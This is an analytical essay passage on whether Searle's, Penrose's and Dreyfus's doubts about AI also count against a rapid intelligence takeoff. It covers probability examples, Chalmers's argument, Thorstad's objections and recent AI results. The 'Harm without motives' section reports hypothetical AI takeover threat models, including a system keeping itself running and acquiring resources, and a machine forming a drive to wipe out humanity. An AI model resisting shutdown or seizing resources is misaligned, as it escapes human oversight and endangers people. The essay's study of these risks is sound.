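
By the end of the century Searle was writing about forecasts of machines that surpass people. In 1999 The New York Review of Books published his review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to "vastly exceed us in intelligence" very soon. In October 2014 the magazine published his review of *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such machines could destroy humanity.

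MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the review at length. Searle thought it was "not a real danger" that superintelligent computers would turn on people and kill them of their own accord. His reasoning was roughly this:

- A malicious superintelligence would need a real motive for destroying people.
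- Only something conscious can have real motives.
- Computers are not conscious, and programming them to behave as if they had a psychology does not give them one.

Searle granted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer flying an aircraft is conscious. He also found it easy to imagine a conscious programmer sending out robots to kill every human they recognized. According to Levine's summary of the view in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, computers are dangerous only in the way that fire and nuclear reactions are, because people can misuse them.

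So in 2014 Searle based a claim about AI's consequences directly on his reason for doubting AI. But because the claim is about what machines would want rather than what they could do, someone could accept all three steps and still expect a takeoff, in which machines improve each other until they far surpass people. Searle wrote that such machines would have, "literally speaking, no intelligence", but a machine could lack intelligence in his sense and still do better than people at every intellectual task.

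The third step also goes further than the Chinese room argument supports. By Searle's own summary, the argument shows only that a program doesn't guarantee consciousness, not that computers lack it. He had also allowed that an artificial machine with the causal powers of a brain would have a real mind. Such a machine could have real motives, including malicious ones, and his reassurance would not apply to it.

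### Harm without motives

Most replies to Searle's review dispute the first step. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. MIRI uses the case to show that a program can cause harm without being malicious, by being very efficient at something its programmers did not intend.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explained how this might happen with a much more capable machine. If the machine can control many quantities but the goal its designers gave it depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program that runs a dam might be designed to produce as much electricity as possible, with no instructions about the fish downstream. If draining the river produces slightly more electricity, the program will drain it, even though that would kill the fish. Russell added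 that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both would help it carry out its task.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström grants Searle's Chinese room argument but argues that it doesn't rule out an uprising. He uses "z-desire" (z for zombie) to mean something that functions as a desire in a machine but involves no feeling. A chess program that learns by playing against earlier versions of itself may start putting both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, though no programmer told it to. If Searle is right, the program has no desire to do this, but it still moves the rooks there. Häggström asks why a superintelligent machine couldn't similarly form a z-desire to wipe out humanity if people were obstructing its goal.

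Searle's own robot example supports a similar point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which the robot smashes much of Tokyo while the man inside follows his instructions without knowing what is happening. The example is meant to show that the man is not the one acting, but it also shows that the robot could do this damage without anyone inside it meaning harm.

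These replies show that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious, but not that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. For that, its goals would have to conflict with what people need, it would have to plan in the real world as well as a chess program plans on a board, and people would have to fail to stop it. Searle could have disputed any of these points, but consciousness has little to do with them. Bostrom had written that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience), so Searle was attacking an assumption Bostrom had not made.

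### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that consciousness does not work by algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers follow. As Nelson summarizes the argument in *Mathematics and the Mind*, no algorithm produces all the statements of arithmetic that mathematicians can see to be true.

The argument depends on Gödel's theorem. Suppose a machine prints statements about arithmetic by following fixed rules, and everything it prints is true. Gödel found a way to construct a statement of arithmetic, for any sufficiently powerful machine of this kind, that amounts to "this machine will never print this statement". If the machine printed it, the statement would be false, but the machine prints only truths, so it never prints this one. The statement is therefore true. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows a truth that the machine will never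 print.

Logicians call this statement the machine's Gödel sentence. Adding it to the rules doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence.

Penrose applied this to mathematicians themselves:

1. Suppose that some algorithm accounts for everything mathematicians can see to be true in arithmetic.
2. That algorithm has a Gödel sentence, which it can never produce.
3. Mathematicians can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
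4. So they can see something that the algorithm cannot produce, which contradicts the first step.

J. R. Lucas had made much the same argument in 1961, and critics had replied that the algorithm in a person's head might be too complicated for that person to examine, in which case nobody could work out its Gödel sentence. Penrose answered that mathematicians don't defer to "obscure rules that we can never hope to understand", because they can reduce every proof to simple and obvious steps. This does not follow, as Butterfield argued in *An undefended flank* in 1990, because each step of a proof can be easy to check even if the brain process that checks it is too complicated to understand.

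### Do mathematicians know that they are consistent?

The standard objection is to the third step. The machine's Gödel sentence is true only if the machine is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its Gödel sentence. Mathematicians would therefore have to know that their reasoning is consistent to see that their own Gödel sentence is true.

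People can prove only that if a formal system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a reply to Penrose's second book on the subject, that a computer could prove this conditional too. So any advantage people have must be that they know they are consistent and the computer doesn't know that it is.

In his 1990 commentary on Penrose, Chalmers suggests that people trust, rather than know, that their mathematical systems are consistent. A programmer could in principle give a computer the same "built-in faith". Such faith can be wrong. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building a system for arithmetic in which Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction.

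People also hold beliefs that contradict one another and still reason well enough. Armstrong and colleagues think Lucas assumed, without saying so, that a real computer program would behave like a perfect logical system rather than like a person. A program that makes mistakes and corrects some of them later might do mathematics much as people do, and Gödel's theorem would give no reason to think people could always outdo it.

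Penrose could reply that mathematicians' mistakes are only slips, and that their understanding is sound once they have corrected them, but this assumes that they would all end up seeing the same truths. Doyle objected that Penrose gave little support for the idea that mathematicians share one notion of truth that doesn't change as they learn. Chalmers gives the example of the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite collections that some mathematicians "see" to be true and others "see" to be false. Penrose could answer this by keeping to ordinary arithmetic, where mathematicians rarely disagree, but the mathematicians would still need to know that they themselves were consistent. Despite these objections, philosophers still write replies to the argument, as Wrigley does in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*.

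### What Penrose's limit would mean for takeoff

Plus Magazine's *Shadows of the Mind*, a review of Penrose's 1994 book, says that if Penrose is right, the brain can do at least one thing that no computer ever can. This limit would affect a computer's answers, unlike the missing understanding in Searle's room, which people outside could never detect. Mathematicians could recognize some truths of arithmetic that the computer could not, even with more speed or memory.

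If Penrose is right, no computer could be an ultraintelligent machine as Good defined it, because Good required such a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities. But takeoff requires less than that, since a computer could fail to recognize certain truths of arithmetic and still design better computers than any engineer. To rule out takeoff, Penrose would also have to claim that designing better machines takes the same kind of insight as recognizing those truths, and that computers cannot find a way to do it without that insight.

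Penrose did think that insight was involved in much more than Gödel sentences, and in the book he often appeals to intuition and judgment. If inventing a new kind of computer depends on such insight, machines could take over the routine work, but people would still have to supply the ideas, and progress would continue at roughly a human pace. This seems the best way to turn Penrose's view into an objection to takeoff, but it would depend mostly on the claim that engineering invention requires such insight, which Gödel's theorem does not support.

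Chess shows why the second of the two claims is doubtful. According to *Penrose's Triangles*, a review of a later book, Penrose used the game to illustrate how a computer's methods differ from the non-computational thinking that he believed makes human minds ultimately superior. But the computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Even if Kasparov had a kind of insight that Deep Blue lacked, calculation was enough to win. It could also be enough in engineering, and AI's later results in mathematics suggest that it can be enough even in the field Penrose chose.

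Penrose's limit also applies only to computers. He believed that describing consciousness would require new physics that nobody had yet found. If the brain uses a physical process that no computer can imitate, engineers who understood that process might build a device that uses it, and the Gödel argument would not limit what the device could do. Such a device might take a very long time to invent, but it could then start a takeoff.

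### What Penrose said about machines surpassing people

At the start of *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose wrote that people's pride does not suffer when machines outdo them physically, but that thinking has been "a very human prerogative". If machines one day surpass people at thinking, he asked, will people not have "surrendered that unique superiority to our creations"? Greater Kashmir's *Read the passage can a computer have a mind* reprints the passage.

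This is close to Turing's remark that the species would feel humbled. Penrose was asking here about human pride, not about whether the machines would go on to improve themselves or whether anyone could control them. His answer in the rest of the book was that computers will not get that far. Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man* reports his view that they can never emulate consciousness. On that view, asking what would follow if a computer matched people starts from an impossible premise, but readers who think his Gödel argument fails get no answer to his opening question.

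## Whether reasons for doubting AI also count against takeoff

Schwartz seems to have thought human-level AI was a long way off, but he saw little reason to rule out a fast takeoff if it arrived. These views are consistent, but someone who thinks intelligence is very hard to build may suspect that it is also very hard to improve. In that case, their reason for doubting AI is also a reason for doubting takeoff.

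Probability makes the question more exact. For a takeoff that starts from human-level AI,

P(takeoff) = P(AI) × P(takeoff given AI)

A critic who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, and that takeoff has a 50 per cent chance if it does, should give takeoff a 5 per cent chance. Chalmers points out that a machine well below the human level could in principle start a takeoff if it could improve itself. A full calculation would add the chance of a takeoff that starts this way, though he thinks it is far from obvious that such machines will exist.

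The last factor is the hardest to judge because it is a conditional probability, which the mathematician Thomas Bayes described in 1763 as "the probability of the second on the supposition the first happens" (quoted in Eva, Shear and Fitelson, *Four Approaches to Supposition*, 2021). Critics have to suppose that AI has succeeded and then revise their other opinions to fit, including their opinion of how hard AI is.

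### A worked example

A hypothetical critic is 80 per cent sure that, on hard problems, each further gain takes far more searching than the last. All the numbers here are invented.

| | If the search cost is steep | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's confidence today | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that AI succeeds | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of takeoff if AI succeeds | 10% | 70% |

Weighting the last row by the critic's confidence today would wrongly give 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70%, or 22 per cent, for takeoff given AI.

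This is a mistake, because AI's success should make the critic much less sure that the cost is steep. In an example with 1,000 possible futures, the cost is steep in 800, and AI succeeds in 40 of those. AI also succeeds in 100 of the 200 where the cost is not steep. The critic was therefore wrong about the cost in 100 of the 140 futures where AI succeeds. Takeoff follows in 4 of the 40 and 70 of the 100, which makes 74 out of 140, or 53 per cent.

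The critic can still think takeoff unlikely, since it happens in only 74 of the 1,000 futures, but almost all of that doubt is now about whether AI will succeed.

If we change only AI's chance of success under a steep cost, to 40 per cent, AI succeeds in 320 of the 800 steep-cost futures and, as before, in 100 of the others. Takeoff follows in 32 of the first group and 70 of the second, or 102 of the 420 successes (24 per cent). Success is now weak evidence against a steep cost, so the critic should still believe the cost is steep and expect it to slow the machines down as well.

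If a steep search cost ruled AI out completely, the answer would be 70 per cent, because AI could succeed only where the cost was not steep. So separation depends on whether success would refute the reason for doubting AI, and on whether that reason has anything to do with takeoff. If the last row of the table had the same figure in both columns, the critic's opinion about search cost would make no difference to how likely takeoff is, given AI.

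### Learning that AI has succeeded, or imagining a miracle

People make the same mistake outside philosophy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best an even chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75 per cent. *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that Silver went wrong by estimating Trump's chances at the later stages without assuming he had passed the earlier ones. It adds that people who know to make this assumption still adjust their estimates too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one. One election is weak evidence of how common the error is, but a critic who can barely imagine AI seems likely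 to make it.

The 22 per cent figure is the answer to a different question. Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, use the example of an office fire alarm to distinguish two ways of supposing that something is true. If Alice supposes that the alarm is ringing as though she had just learned it, her estimate of the chance of a fire should rise from 0.5 to 3.2 per cent. If she supposes that a "local miracle" set it off, her estimate should stay at 0.5 per cent. She should think an evacuation equally likely in both cases, because in this example a fire leads to an evacuation only through the alarm.

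The invented critic's case is different because the difficulty of search affects both AI and what happens afterwards. If AI appeared by a miracle in a world as difficult as the critic believes ours is, the chance of takeoff would be 22 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if AI appeared in the ordinary way. Anyone deciding how to prepare for AI needs the second figure, because real laboratories would have to develop AI in the ordinary way.

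Grammar often shows which kind of supposition a speaker has in mind. In a well-known example that Eva and colleagues use, if Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, the president would have left Dallas unharmed. Schwartz's phrase "if artificial intelligences can be created at all" sounds like the first, in which the speaker supposes that they learn something new about the actual world. On that reading, he was asking what to expect if the obstacles turned out not to rule out AI. But grammar is an imperfect guide, because critics did not choose their verbs with this distinction in mind.

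### Would success refute the doubt?

Lighthill and Schwartz doubted AI partly because of the combinatorial explosion. Whether that doubt also counts against takeoff depends on how AI succeeds. Researchers could find methods that drastically cut the number of possibilities, as good move ordering does in chess. Those methods would probably help machines design better machines, so little of the original doubt would apply to takeoff. But a laboratory could also succeed by buying enormous amounts of computing while the possibilities multiplied as fast as ever. The next improvement would then cost far more, and the critic would have a good reason to expect slow progress.

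Dreyfus argued that programs could not match people because they lack the bodies, needs and shared way of life that let people see what matters. A program that matched people without any of these would refute his argument, which would then give no reason to doubt takeoff. If a robot matched people only after growing up among them, he would be right, and takeoff might be slow unless designers could copy what one robot had learned into the next.

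Searle denied only that the machine understood its answers, so AI's success would not refute him. His doubt also has no bearing on takeoff. Chalmers sets it aside by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, and argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

Penrose thought that computers lack an insight mathematicians have, and that this insight depends on unknown physics. A computer that matched mathematicians in everything would refute him. A device that used that physics would have the insight without refuting him, so his argument would not count against takeoff. His doubt could count against takeoff only if people called a computer "human-level" while it still lacked the insight, and if inventing better machines required that insight.

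Whether a reason for doubting AI also counts against takeoff depends partly on how strictly the critic defines success. If "human-level" includes inventing new kinds of machine as well as people do, human-level AI would refute any argument that machines cannot invent. If it means something looser, such as passing most practical tests, the same argument could still be sound after everyone agreed that AI had succeeded.

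### Does the route matter?

A fact can be evidence for different things depending on how it came about. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) gives an example in which Al and Betty each toss a coin and a spectator learns that at least one landed heads. If the spectator learns it from a sign that says only this, the chance that both landed heads is one-third. If the spectator instead sees one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is or seeing the other land, the chance is one-half. Yablo thinks the usual rule for updating beliefs leaves out such differences, though he allows that its defenders can handle them by counting the circumstances as part of the evidence.

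The same is true of learning that human-level AI exists. Suppose takeoff has a 60 per cent chance if AI comes from machine learning and a 20 per cent chance if it comes from copying a brain. Someone who thinks that AI, if achieved, is three times as likely to come from machine learning as from copying a brain should give takeoff a 50 per cent chance. Someone with the opposite odds should give it 30 per cent.

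Copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent, which is a reason to treat copying differently. Chalmers replies that copied brains would still help people find a better method. They could run on faster hardware, work in large groups, or teach researchers how brains think. Nick Bostrom similarly suggests that engineers could quickly improve the first copied brain by simplifying it or by copying more people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that these early improvements might be rapid but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence.

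Doubts about feasibility affect these odds because a critic usually doubts some routes to AI more than others. Dreyfus thought that nobody could write down what an adult knows, but he allowed that someone might build an artificial agent from parts much like those of a human being. He should therefore have expected any success to come from something like a body and a brain. Such an agent may be harder to improve quickly than a program, so his doubt about programs indirectly gives some support to doubts about takeoff. The support is weak, because machine learning also doesn't require people to write everything down, and it is easy to extend.

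### If AI is impossible in principle

Critics who think that no computer could ever match people face an odd difficulty in granting that takeoff would follow if one did. On the standard account, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the sentence false, so it is trivially true whatever B is, as Bjerring describes in *On Counterpossibles*.

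If it is impossible for a computer to match people, then "if a computer matched people, takeoff would follow" and "if a computer matched people, takeoff would not follow" are both true. A critic who grants the first sentence because its condition is impossible has not taken a position on takeoff.

In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson defends the standard account. He compares these sentences to "every golden mountain is a valley", which logicians count as true because there are no golden mountains. He also explains why they sound wrong. It is impossible to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass, so it is trivially true that if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had done it, he would have become Lord Chancellor. But saying so in a discussion of English politics would mislead the audience, who would assume some connection between geometry and the office.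 The speaker should say instead that Hobbes could not have done it. By the same reasoning, a critic whose only ground for granting takeoff is that AI is impossible should say that AI is impossible and leave takeoff out.

Berto, French and colleagues (2017) reject the standard account in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*. They consider the claim that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared. They think this is plainly false, because the children would not have known. To allow such claims to be false, they add impossible worlds to the possible ones and ask what happens in those most like ours. On this account, a critic who thought AI impossible could still make a meaningful claim by saying that takeoff would follow from it, or that it would not.

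But impossible worlds need not obey logic. In Berto and colleagues' system, a statement can be true at such a world while its logical consequences are not. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at everything would be better at designing machines, but that inference might fail at an impossible world where such a machine exists. The critic would have to say which ordinary facts about machines still hold there, and the argument about takeoff would mostly be about that choice.

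Few critics need to claim that AI is impossible in Williamson's sense, meaning that it could not have existed under any circumstances. A machine that is merely beyond present methods or budgets is still possible in this sense. Even a machine that the laws of physics forbid may be possible, if those laws could have been different.

In terms of probability, the difficulty affects only critics who are certain that AI will fail. Eva and colleagues define a conditional probability by dividing by the probability of the premise, which must be above zero. A critic who gives AI no chance would have to divide zero by zero, but one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance can still calculate the conditional probability.

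Someone who is 99 per cent sure of an argument that AI is impossible has to estimate the chance of takeoff given AI from the remaining 1 per cent, because AI can arrive only if the argument is wrong. With the other figures in the worked example, that chance is 70 per cent, and it would be the same if the person were 50 or 99.9 per cent sure of the argument. An argument that AI is impossible in principle therefore gives less support to doubts about takeoff than an argument that AI is merely expensive.

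### Chalmers's argument from AI to superintelligence

Chalmers divides the road to takeoff into steps that a doubter can accept or reject one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

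1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows a much slower rise than many people imagine when they hear "takeoff". Every line is also conditional on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war might stop them, or people might decide not to build such machines.

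Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He takes Dreyfus and Penrose to deny that any computer could reproduce the brain's behavior. He answers that his argument doesn't require the machine to be a computer at all.

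The step from AI to AI+ needs a method that people can improve. Someone could object that human intelligence is the highest possible, or the highest that humans can create. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit.

The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats the same move. If each AI+ machine can build another that exceeds it by at least as much as the first exceeded its own designer, the series will eventually reach AI++. Chalmers suggests that about a hundred steps might be enough, but his proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, has to hold for at least that many. He defends the thesis with the example of Turing, whose design ability he takes to have been only somewhat greater than an average person's. Yet Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed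 nothing important.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He thinks the example of Turing is poor evidence because it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also thinks using it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

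He argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in under 18 months. Doubling every two years, which is already fast, would take twenty years to produce the same growth. Rapid growth also tends to stop. In a 1960 model, the world's population became infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

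Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their circuits between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research. He thinks artificial researchers would have the same trouble, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

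But diminishing returns do not rule out a takeoff by themselves, because the machines doing the research would also be improving. Suppose that whenever machines double in ability, they also do research twice as fast. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. Progress slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last. By this measure the chip figures look favourable to takeoff. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more research than the one before.

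But Thorstad separately objects that a chip with twice the capacity does not make a researcher twice as good. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If the machines' research ability rises by only a fixed amount with each doubling of hardware, even a 15 per cent increase in difficulty eventually outpaces it.

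That conclusion depends on how one measures improvement. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of winning of roughly ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Chalmers had admitted that his own argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad puts the burden on anyone who thinks intelligence grew in proportion to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

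He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process as fast as they like but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Machines might write software very quickly and still have to wait for mines, factories and power stations. The transistors in the best chips are already about ten atoms wide.

These objections make a very fast and very long takeoff less plausible, but they count less against a shorter one, in which machines rise well beyond people and then slow down. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the takeoff idea against recent philosophical criticism, partly with empirical evidence. In its account, rapid progress starts when AI systems can contribute to AI research, which could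 happen before they match people in everything.

### What a doubter about AI can still accept

A critic who claims only that there will be no human-level AI rejects the first premise of Chalmers's argument, and so has no reason to accept its conclusion. But the critic can still accept the next two steps, from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++, because both are conditional on a certain machine existing. For example, someone could accept both steps while thinking that AI needs another two centuries of work, or far more money than anyone will spend.

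Takeoff is harder to accept for someone who doubts AI because of search costs. This critic can easily accept the step to AI+, since a method that has just reached the human level can probably go slightly further. But the step to AI++ needs a long series of improvements, which may stall if the cost of each one rises steeply. Thorstad's fishing argument gives the critic a version of this doubt that AI's success would not refute. Chipmakers succeeded for forty years by spending more as their research became steadily less productive. If AI arrives in that way, the critic's position matches the second version of the worked example, in which the probability of takeoff given AI is 24 per cent.

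Dreyfus could have accepted every step and objected only to "soon after", if each new machine had to spend years growing up. Weizenbaum, who set no limit on machine intelligence, had no evident reason to reject any step. But he asked scientists to refuse certain work, and if enough of them refused, they could stop the series even though the machines were possible. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent the work. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop such research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

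## What has happened to the doubts and to the takeoff claim

In 1972 Dreyfus could point out that computers played poor chess, had proved no interesting new theorems and could not translate ordinary language. Computers now do all three well. Researchers achieved this with several methods, only some of which Dreyfus had argued against.

### Chess, theorems and translation

Computers mastered chess first. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, worked much as Lighthill had described, by searching ahead and scoring positions with an evaluation function. Its special chips examined about 200 million positions a second, and chess masters helped its programmers choose what to score. Dreyfus had expected programs to have serious difficulty imitating a master's sense of the board with explicit rules. Deep Blue mostly did without that sense and made up for it by calculating.

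Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero acquired something closer to it. The program started with only the rules, played against itself, and trained a neural network to judge positions and suggest promising moves. It then beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Dreyfus described strong players as playing this way, seeing where the game is interesting before they work through the moves.

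Simon had expected a computer to produce an important new theorem by 1967. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map, but the ideas were theirs and the computer only checked cases. A better candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, which William McCune's program EQP proved in 1996 by searching through the consequences of the axioms. If that theorem is important enough to count, Simon's prediction came true about thirty years late.

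The results of autumn 2026 are on a much larger scale. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Current models learn first from enormous amounts of text and then from practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, without anyone writing out a procedure for each theorem.

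No single date marks the success of machine translation. In the 1960s an American advisory committee found that nobody had machine-translated general scientific text or was likely to soon, and government funding stopped. Around 1990 IBM researchers gave up writing grammar rules and had a computer count how words matched in the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016.

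Interpreting Bar-Hillel's playpen sentence takes more than word counts, because the reader has to know which meaning fits the situation. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of similar sentences. In one, the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and the test-taker has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019 language models were getting about 90 per cent of the standard set right, although nobody had programmed them with rules about how objects fit into suitcases.

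### What the new proofs mean for Penrose

Strictly speaking, these proofs don't refute Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. A formal proof follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules, so a computer that printed every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach it, though that could take billions of years. Penrose could accept this, since he claimed that mathematicians can also see the truth of a statement that a given machine will never print. A theorem that a machine has proved is not a statement of that kind.

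The proofs do count against the wider claim that mathematical discovery needs an insight computers lack. If it did, we would expect computers to help with calculation but fail on problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. A defender of Penrose could reply that the models find proofs without understanding them, but then the lack of understanding doesn't affect the results. That would make Penrose's position much like Searle's, which puts no limit on what a computer can do.

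OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that a proof checker can verify, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The rest depend on human readers to catch mistakes. Penrose's argument is about a machine that prints only truths, which describes neither the model nor a human mathematician, since both sometimes make mistakes.

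In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues looked for a testable prediction in Lucas's version of the argument and settled on the claim that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI. The autumn's results show little if any sign of such a problem. A computer had already checked a proof of Gödel's theorem by 1986, three years before Penrose's book appeared.

### Was Dreyfus right?

People who defend Dreyfus today point out that the programs he attacked did fail. Nobody wrote rules that let a computer hold a conversation, and the systems that can do it learned from examples. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who had compiled the timeline that quotes Schwartz, came to a similar view when he studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research and grantmaking organization. He expected to find little of value in Dreyfus's 1965 report but changed his mind when he read it. He judged its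 criticisms of 1960s AI "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He added that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a "digital computer", Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with explicit rules.

The opponents reply that today's models run on digital computers and have no human body, childhood or needs. Armstrong and colleagues called the 1965 report's predictions "astoundingly prescient", but they thought Dreyfus had pushed them to extremes. They quoted his conclusion that nothing could then be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and that in the long run people would have to think of non-digital machines. By 2014, they noted, digital machines could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguous language.

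That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's reading. If Dreyfus had objected only to explicit rules, he could have recommended a different way of programming the same computers. He also based his case in the 1972 book on bodies, needs and a shared way of life.

Dreyfus's defenders can answer that the models get all this second-hand, since people with bodies and needs wrote the text they learn from. This is probably true, and it may explain why the models work. But Dreyfus thought nobody could write down the shared background. People had written down enough of it, scattered through billions of pages about other things, for a machine to learn what it needed without anyone listing the facts and without living a human life.

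His most carefully stated claim, that nobody could program a computer directly with fully formed adult intelligence, still looks right, since nobody has. He was more tentative about a "child computer" that would start with little and learn the rest, saying only that he doubted it. This doubt was the more important claim, and it was wrong for language, chess and mathematics.

His emphasis on the body may hold up better for physical skill. Armstrong and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, which is that reasoning takes little computation while seeing and moving take an enormous amount. Even Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings. Muehlhauser found that Simon wrote this in the same passage as his 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, one of the most quoted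 examples of AI hype.

### Lighthill, Schwartz and Searle

Lighthill looked ahead only to the end of the century, and he was right that no general-purpose robot would appear by then. He was wrong that engineering and biology would absorb the useful parts of AI. Schwartz and his co-authors were right when they said in 1986 that researchers were far from a computer equivalent of the brain.

The combinatorial explosion, which both men blamed, still exists. Researchers got around it with far more computing power and with networks that learn which possibilities to ignore, rather than with the sharp algorithms Schwartz had recommended. McCarthy did not foresee this solution either. He thought the real difficulty was expressing common-sense knowledge, but today's models have a good deal of common sense even though nobody has worked out how to express it.

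Searle is harder to score, since he allowed that a computer might behave exactly like a person. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the intuitions in his 1980 paper:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning might help people design better AI.
- Symbolic AI would fail, because its programmers mistook labels such as "big" and "block" for understanding.
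- A project using brain-like parts would be more likely to succeed than one that copied only what the mind does.

In 2014 they counted the first two as correct because researchers had moved away from symbolic AI. That shift is good evidence for the second but not for the first, because engineers could have moved on without help from philosophers, and as far as anyone can tell, they mostly did.

They left the third open. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the program as the human 73 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 ran on ordinary digital chips, so a project without brain-like parts seems to have passed the test first. A neural network is loosely brain-like, but it is still a program, and Searle meant his argument to cover every program.

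### Forecasts that were too early, then too late

The sceptics were right about timing for decades, but Muehlhauser's study suggests that the hype they opposed can be overstated. He found that it peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts talked about expecting human-level AI soon, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. Researchers themselves coined "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn their colleagues about overselling.

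Some of the famous predictions may not be genuine. The 1970 *Life* article that Dreyfus used as an example of takeoff talk attributed its forecast of human-level AI within a few years to Minsky. He denied making the forecast and wrote a long rebuttal. Other researchers said the reporter had described demonstrations that never took place.

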